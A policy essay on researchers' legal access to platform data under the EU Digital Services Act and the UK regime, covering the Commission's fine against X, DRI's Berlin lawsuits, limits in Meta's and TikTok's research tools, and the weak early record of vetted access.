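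In December 2025 the US State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners from the country, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor. The campaigners included Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Researchers who criticise a platform now have to consider whether they might be refused a visa or lose one, even if they never break the platform's terms of service.

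The administration also backed X in court, asking on 24 September 2026 to join the cases in which X and Musk are challenging the EU's €120 million fine. Alliance Defending Freedom's *X launches historic challenge to EU censorship law* (2026), from a conservative legal group supporting X, calls the DSA "a sweeping censorship regime". The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) gives more technical reasons. It objects that the Commission reached beyond its territory, and that it looked past X's corporate structure to Musk himself and to unrelated companies he owns.

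Those are serious legal questions, but they aren't about censorship. The fine wasn't either. It concerned paid verification badges, the ad archive and researchers' access to data (Digital Watch's *EU DSA fine against X heads to court in key test case*). Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote a Commission spokesman who called the EU's lawmaking its "sovereign right". They also note that the Justice Department had intervened for another of Musk's companies two months earlier. The court doesn't have to let the United States intervene, and it refused a similar request in Apple's Irish tax case in 2017.

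The censorship charge would be stronger if it focused on the Commission's other powers. The Commission can fine platforms for refusing researchers access, and it also judges whether platforms have done enough about systemic risks, some of which come from lawful posts. A platform might quietly remove such posts to stay on good terms with the Commission, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

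In all of these episodes, officials used whatever powers they had against speech they disliked, and they came from more than one party and both sides of the Atlantic. None of the episodes involved a platform changing how it treats lawful posts because it had to give data to researchers. This is only mild reassurance, because the European duty is new and such a change would be hard to see from outside.

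### Designs that leave officials less room

The simplest way for a law to reduce these risks is to require platforms to hand over records rather than explain their decisions. Auditors could learn a great deal from impressions by group, prices and the dates of ranking changes, and an official can check these records without judging anyone's opinions. The law should also define its scope by platform or audience size rather than by topic, which caused legal trouble for Maryland and California. For example, it could cover every ad on the largest platforms or every post with over a million views.

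The risk of misuse also depends on who receives the data. If the records go to researchers and the law forbids officials to demand them, an attorney general cannot use a study of political posts to find people to investigate. This is a reason to keep the clause in the Knight Institute's draft that bars researchers from passing data to the government, with an exception for fraudulent ads.

Penalties should apply only to companies that refuse to share data or deliberately falsify it, and should never restrict posts. In Maryland, by contrast, the state could ask a court to take down an ad because a website's paperwork was missing. It would be safer still if the regulator that enforces access had no say over which posts platforms allow, so that a company could dispute a data request without worrying about the regulator's other powers.

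The hardest choice is who approves researchers, and the American bill's answer looks worse than it did in 2021. In April 2025 the NSF said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, and it cancelled hundreds of grants. The FTC, which would write the privacy rules, investigated Media Matters. Either agency could stop a study without openly rejecting it. The NSF could find that a proposal on election rumours lacks merit, and the FTC could require safeguards that no university can afford.

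Lancieri and colleagues suggest that approval should depend on a study's methods. This would help, especially if the agency had to publish its reasons and researchers could appeal to a judge. Letting any of several independent bodies approve a project would help more, because a hostile government would have to capture all of them to block a project. But researchers could then go to the least demanding body, so the security rules would need to be the same for everyone.

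Protection for scraping and data donation is the hardest part of the bill to attack under the First Amendment because it doesn't compel platforms to speak. It is also the hardest part for an unfriendly administration to block because no one has to approve the research, provided Congress writes the conditions into the statute instead of leaving them to the FTC.

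## How the legal duty works in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has required the largest platforms to give researchers public data since August 2023 and non-public data since October 2025. The United Kingdom passed a law in 2025 that allows a similar duty but has not yet created it. The US Congress has not yet voted on one. So almost all the evidence on how such a duty works comes from the EU.

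### Asking for public data

Researchers who want public data apply to the platform, which decides whether they qualify. A regulator can't apply on their behalf, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The platform has to accept researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and ask for no more data than they need. They may use the data only for research that adds to the understanding of systemic risks in the EU.

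The platform must give access "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible. The DSA sets no deadline in days, so a platform can drag out an application by asking one question after another. But the DSA gives it no ground for refusing a qualified researcher, so it can't turn one down because it dislikes the topic.

Most platforms have responded by setting up a research API with an application form and a contract. Bekavac and Mayer cite a Commission report that found some platforms make researchers submit drafts before publication. A platform has good reason to check a draft for personal data, but seeing the whole draft early also lets it prepare a rebuttal or raise objections.

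### Asking for non-public data

Vetted access takes longer and goes through a regulator:

1. The researcher checks that public data would not be enough, then applies through an EU portal to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides, which takes about 80 working days. A regulator elsewhere can only give an opinion.
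3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if handing the data over would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It has to suggest an alternative, and the regulator rules on that within another 15 days.
5. The platform provides the data, and the researcher publishes the results free of charge.

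Applicants must meet the conditions for access to public data, belong to a research organisation, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Most of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications.

### Journalists and chatbots

Most journalists can't get vetted access. EU law defines a research organisation as a university, an institute or another body whose main purpose is scientific research and that works on a non-profit basis or in the public interest. A newspaper doesn't meet this definition, so a reporter would have to join a university's project.

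Public data is easier for journalists to get. In its decision on X, the Commission found that a platform can't reject people merely because they have no affiliation or live outside the EU, which helps freelancers. It is less clear whether a newspaper funded by advertising is "independent from commercial interests", since it competes with platforms for advertisers. No court or regulator appears to have decided this. A non-profit newsroom such as ProPublica would have a better case.

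The Commission also extended the duty in August 2026, when it added Reddit and Roblox to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is on the search engine list because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for AI systems, according to a conference talk summarised by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. The heaviest duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so these three services should have to comply with them from December 2026.

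Reddit has to give qualifying researchers public data, and it can't charge them if the Commission applies the view it took of X. For ChatGPT, public-data access may yield very little because usually only the user sees a conversation. Vetted access could yield much more, such as how often ChatGPT answered questions about an election and which websites it cited. OpenAI might argue that the duty doesn't cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

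### The decision against X

X was the first company that the Commission fined under the DSA. Marsh and Seiling group the Commission's complaints about researcher access under four headings:

- X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly.
- It handled applications badly.
- It limited how much data researchers could collect, and for how long.
- It forbade them to collect public data independently, for example by scraping.

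The Commission upheld all of these complaints except the one about how long access lasted. The upheld complaints account for €40 million of the €120 million fine.

Marsh and Seiling give an example of how X read the eligibility rules. An American researcher wants to collect posts about attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, some in the EU. X would have objected that the researcher was not in the EU, that the study was about how people misuse X rather than how X works, and that some of the posts concerned other countries. The Commission rejected all three objections. Studying how manipulators operate elsewhere can help explain how they might target a European election.

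For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and did not accept any. It told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions. It often asked for more detail on one point and then rejected the application on another. The researchers it accepted got the equivalent of its $5,000-a-month plan, with about a tenth of the posts that Twitter had once given academics for free.

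In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of researchers' applications for access to its data. This is the most quoted number in the decision, and *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) presents it as X's normal rate. But it covers only one month, and most of the other rates are blacked out in the copy that the House Judiciary Committee published in January 2026. Some of the rejected applicants may not have qualified, but X was rejecting people for reasons that the law doesn't allow, so bad applications alone don't explain the low rate.

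The Commission also found that X's ad repository broke Article 39, which requires it to be searchable and accessible through an API. X took 200 seconds to produce each report, so a researcher who needed 1,000 reports, one after another, would have waited more than 55 hours. At the 15 seconds the Commission thought possible, the wait would have been about four hours. Roughly half of the ads in a sample were also missing, which is worse because researchers can plan around a slow archive but can't tell whether an ad missing from an incomplete one ever ran.

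### X's action plan and appeal

X had to propose a remedy by mid-April 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access, and change its terms so that they no longer forbid these researchers to scrape public data. It also promised to give its ad repository better search, faster responses, more information and an API.

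The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, reviewed X's plan in June and judged it "overall inadequate". The Board thought some of the changes would help but found the proposed audit of them too weak. The Commission still accepted the plan in July, after clarifying several points that X has to follow. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit.

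Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much. X also promised only to remove its contractual ban on scraping, so it could still block researchers by technical means, as Facebook did when it disabled ProPublica's extension. Whether the plan works will depend largely on what the auditor checks. An auditor could confirm that X has an application form and no fee, or could compare what the API returns with what users see on the site. Bekavac and Palmieri recommend the comparison, which Bekavac and Mayer have already made for Instagram and TikTok.

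X's challenge to the decision is still before the EU's General Court. The U.S. Department of Justice describes it as the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so X still has to carry out its plan. But if the court agrees with X that the Commission interpreted researchers' rights too broadly, X could go back to its narrower rules, and other platforms could adopt them.

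### Suing in Berlin

The Commission took more than two years to act against X, which is too slow for someone studying an upcoming election. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, tried going to court instead. Heise's *Data access for researchers* describes its first attempt. In April 2024, DRI asked X for data on European elections, and X responded with questions and delays. In January 2025, DRI made a new request for the German federal election and gave X a week to decide. When X missed the deadline, DRI went to the Berlin Regional Court, which ordered X on 6 February to hand over the data.

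X then objected that the judge had spent three months of his legal training at the Society for Civil Rights, the group helping DRI sue. The court removed him and, after a hearing in May, when the election was over, lifted the order. It accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA and could sue in Germany, but thought DRI had waited too long to claim urgency. German courts usually expect an applicant for an urgent order to act within a month or two. DRI never got the data, and it and its partner had to pay the costs.

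That rule rewards a platform for stalling, because researchers who negotiate patiently lose their claim to urgency. For its next project, on the Hungarian election of 2026, DRI set X strict deadlines and went to court as soon as X refused. A different judge at the same court decided that Germany was the wrong place to sue. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court overruled him and ordered X to give DRI access to its public data through the API until 30 June, without quotas.

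The appeal judges treated an unlawful refusal of data as a civil wrong, which let them hear the case in Germany. Otherwise, DRI would have had to sue in Ireland, where X has its EU headquarters and losing a lawsuit can be very expensive. X argued that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". The judges rejected both arguments. The DSA requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, not political ones. That may not reassure people who already suspect the DSA of serving governments, since about three-quarters of DRI's income in 2023 came from the German foreign ministry and the EU.

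The ruling establishes that researchers can enforce the right to public data themselves, without waiting for the Commission. Other German courts don't have to follow it, though, and it was an urgent case about an election with a fixed date. A study of how videos about self-harm spread has no such date, so a court might tell the researchers to bring an ordinary lawsuit, which could outlast their funding. Most published accounts of the case are by the lawyers who brought it, who naturally stress its importance. *Data access under the DSA*, by DRI's law firm Hausfeld, calls it a landmark.

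### What Meta and TikTok let researchers see

In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also broken the rules on researcher access. It said their application procedures were burdensome and their tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company can answer before the Commission decides.

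More than a year later, neither company appears to have received a final decision on access. Part of Meta's case ended on 30 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's promises, now legally binding, to make it easier for users to report illegal posts and appeal against moderation decisions. The promises do not cover researchers' access to data.

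The best available test of the Commission's accusation is Bekavac and Mayer's comparison of two feeds with the research tools, which they queried between March and June 2025. On TikTok they could search for each video by its number. Meta's library gives posts new identifiers, so they had to match posts by other means and check doubtful cases by hand.

On Instagram, Meta's follower threshold alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. Meta has lowered it twice since the account finished collecting them:

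| Meta's threshold | Introduced | Posts in the test feed from accounts below it |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 followers | Before the test | 49.35% |
| 1,000 followers | 11 November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 followers | 10 November 2025 | 2.47% |

Bekavac and Palmieri still used the 49.35% figure in July 2026 without mentioning that the threshold had changed. The figure is evidence of what Meta thought the law allowed in 2024, but not of what the library leaves out now.

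The other gaps are harder for a company to close by changing a number. Both tools add new material after a delay of up to four days for new accounts on Meta's platforms and up to 48 hours for TikTok videos. If someone opens an Instagram account on Friday, spreads a false story and deletes everything on Monday, the library may never include the posts. Stories and live broadcasts usually disappear before the tools can record them. Some of the material that disappears has had a large audience. Of the TikTok posts that went offline within weeks, between 32.5% and 42% had passed 100,000 plays, and 7% to 9.6% had passed a million.

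Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that have gone offline. That protects a teenager who regrets a video, but it also erases the evidence when a platform removes a propaganda network. The platforms could tell researchers how many posts they removed, why, and how many people had seen them, without restoring the posts.

Meta also limits researchers to 1,000 queries a week. Bekavac and Palmieri say that downloading the comments on a handful of viral posts would use up the limit. So even a researcher who gets immediate, free access from Meta may be unable to do their study.

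The percentages would differ for users who watch less politics, but the delays and quotas are the companies' own rules and apply to everyone.

### Vetted access so far

The EU portal for vetted access opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms. A Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that no applicant had obtained data by then, but that regulators were getting closer to approving the first requests. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a later count.

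Forty-nine is a small number for the whole EU in almost seven months. TikTok says that it alone has let almost 1,000 research teams use its public data. One reason may be the amount of work it takes to apply. *If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, two of the first applicants, describes the work they did.

Two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities wanted to study how influencers and live streamers on TikTok earned money from political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that are public but hard to get through TikTok's API, and for internal records such as which posts users had reported. They applied to the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

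The Irish regulator found that the applicants had not proved that they worked for a research organisation, although they were full-time university staff. Their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. The regulator also wanted more information about their independence from commercial interests, their data security, the amount of data and the period they had requested, and what they would publish.

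Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, but it was a legal filing that a platform could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They admit that they applied before the regulators had published much guidance, so later applicants may do better.

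Still, two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how to apply under Article 40. If they failed five conditions, a small university without a legal department would probably struggle too. A regulator has good reason to be strict about records that could expose what people watch in private, and it will need to defend each decision against companies with good lawyers. But it could be more flexible about paperwork, for example by letting applicants send a missing translation instead of rejecting them.

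The timetable also rules out some kinds of research. Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, longer than many election campaigns, and the platform can then ask for changes. Vetted access is therefore better suited to explaining an election afterwards than to spotting interference while people are still voting. It is also the only way under the DSA for an outsider to get the predictions and auction results behind ad delivery. By May 2026 nobody had obtained that data this way, so it was still unknown how often platforms would invoke trade secrets.

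### The auditors whom platforms hire

While researchers wait for data, the platforms' own auditors see internal records every year. Their audits have been disappointing so far. Bekavac and Palmieri write that auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist, which matches what Solarova and colleagues found in the reports on YouTube, TikTok and Meta's platforms.

X says its auditor approved its ad repository, which outside testers and the European Commission found seriously faulty. The auditor had better access than the outside testers, so a lack of data can't explain why it missed the problem. This is only one case, and auditors may have persuaded companies to fix other faults before anyone else noticed them.

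The auditors' incentives are also a concern. Bekavac and Palmieri write that X received the only critical report in the first round of audits and then switched to another firm. Companies change auditors for many reasons, including price. But other auditors will have noticed the switch, and a firm that hopes to be rehired has less reason to be critical next time. If the Commission chose the auditors, or made companies keep one for several years, a firm would be less likely to lose its client over a critical report.

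### The United Kingdom

The DSA does not apply in the United Kingdom. British researchers can still use it to request public data, because the Commission decided that applicants need not be in the EU. But their research has to help explain risks in the EU, so a study of how Facebook treats British voters would probably not qualify.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the British government set up a system of researcher access for studies of online safety. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that the government had not done so by September 2026. Boutopoulou is the lead author of a report by a publicly funded taskforce, which recommends building three routes at the same time. Researchers would get clearer official guidance on scraping, and later a safe harbour in law. Users would find it easier to donate their own data. An independent body would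 eventually give researchers data that platforms hold privately, but the government would first have to decide how to fund and govern that body.

Given what has happened in the EU, it makes sense that the taskforce puts guidance on scraping ahead of a new body. The guidance needs no cooperation from platforms and could come quickly, whereas the proposed body might take years to release anything. Britain could also avoid one of the EU's problems by letting a single body handle each application from beginning to end.

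The British regulator, Ofcom, already has strong powers to get data for itself. In February 2026 it ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide figures such as how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. All three challenged the orders in the High Court that October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that X called its order the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Meta objected that Ofcom wanted detailed information on seven services without a clear purpose. Ofcom said that it needed the figures to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed its request.

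Britain's Online Safety Act has a separate scheme that requires platforms to publish transparency reports and sets its own limits on what Ofcom can demand. The scheme could not begin until June 2026. TikTok argued that Ofcom had used its general power to get round those limits.

The judges rejected this argument on 30 October. The Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that they saw the two schemes as having different purposes, since the reports inform the public, while Ofcom wanted the figures for its own work and might not be legally able to publish them. They also rejected the claim that Ofcom had already made up its mind, because Ofcom had consulted the companies before issuing the orders. X had said that complying would cost it millions of pounds, but the court did not find the demands disproportionate, according to The Straits Times'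 *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

The ruling makes official inspection easier in Britain but does not help outside researchers. Ofcom may soon know how many people saw harmful posts on each platform, but academics have no right to check its conclusions. If Ofcom misreads the figures, or a minister does not want to discuss them, outsiders may not be able to tell.

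### What the duty has changed

The EU's duty has given researchers legal arguments they lacked when Facebook closed the New York University accounts. A court has enforced the right to public data, and X has promised to stop charging researchers and to lift its contractual ban on scraping. Meta now includes much smaller accounts in its library. The law isn't the only reason for that change, but Meta last lowered the minimum account size within weeks of the Commission's accusation, which is unlikely to be pure coincidence.

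The duty has not yet restored the access researchers had in 2022. Meta still closed CrowdTangle a year after the duty took effect, and before the fine, even the few academics whom X accepted got far less data than Twitter had given them. The duty has probably helped most on platforms that had never offered researchers any access.

Enforcement has been slow. X's duty began on 28 August 2023, and its deadline for complying falls in January 2027, almost three and a half years later. The fine for obstructing researchers was about $46 million. X would have had to sell its $5,000-a-month plan to about 760 researchers for a year to earn that much, so the fine easily exceeds any income it protected by turning researchers away. But the fine may not exceed the value to X of avoiding three years of scrutiny. A smaller penalty within a few months might have worked better than a large one after two years.

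Researchers' findings have led to at least one change. The test by Mozilla and CheckFirst helped the Commission make its case about X's ad repository, which X has agreed to fix. That change would improve a tool for studying X rather than remove a harm to its users. Nobody can yet point to a study based on vetted access that changed how a platform ranks posts or delivers ads, and none could be expected before the first researchers receive their data.
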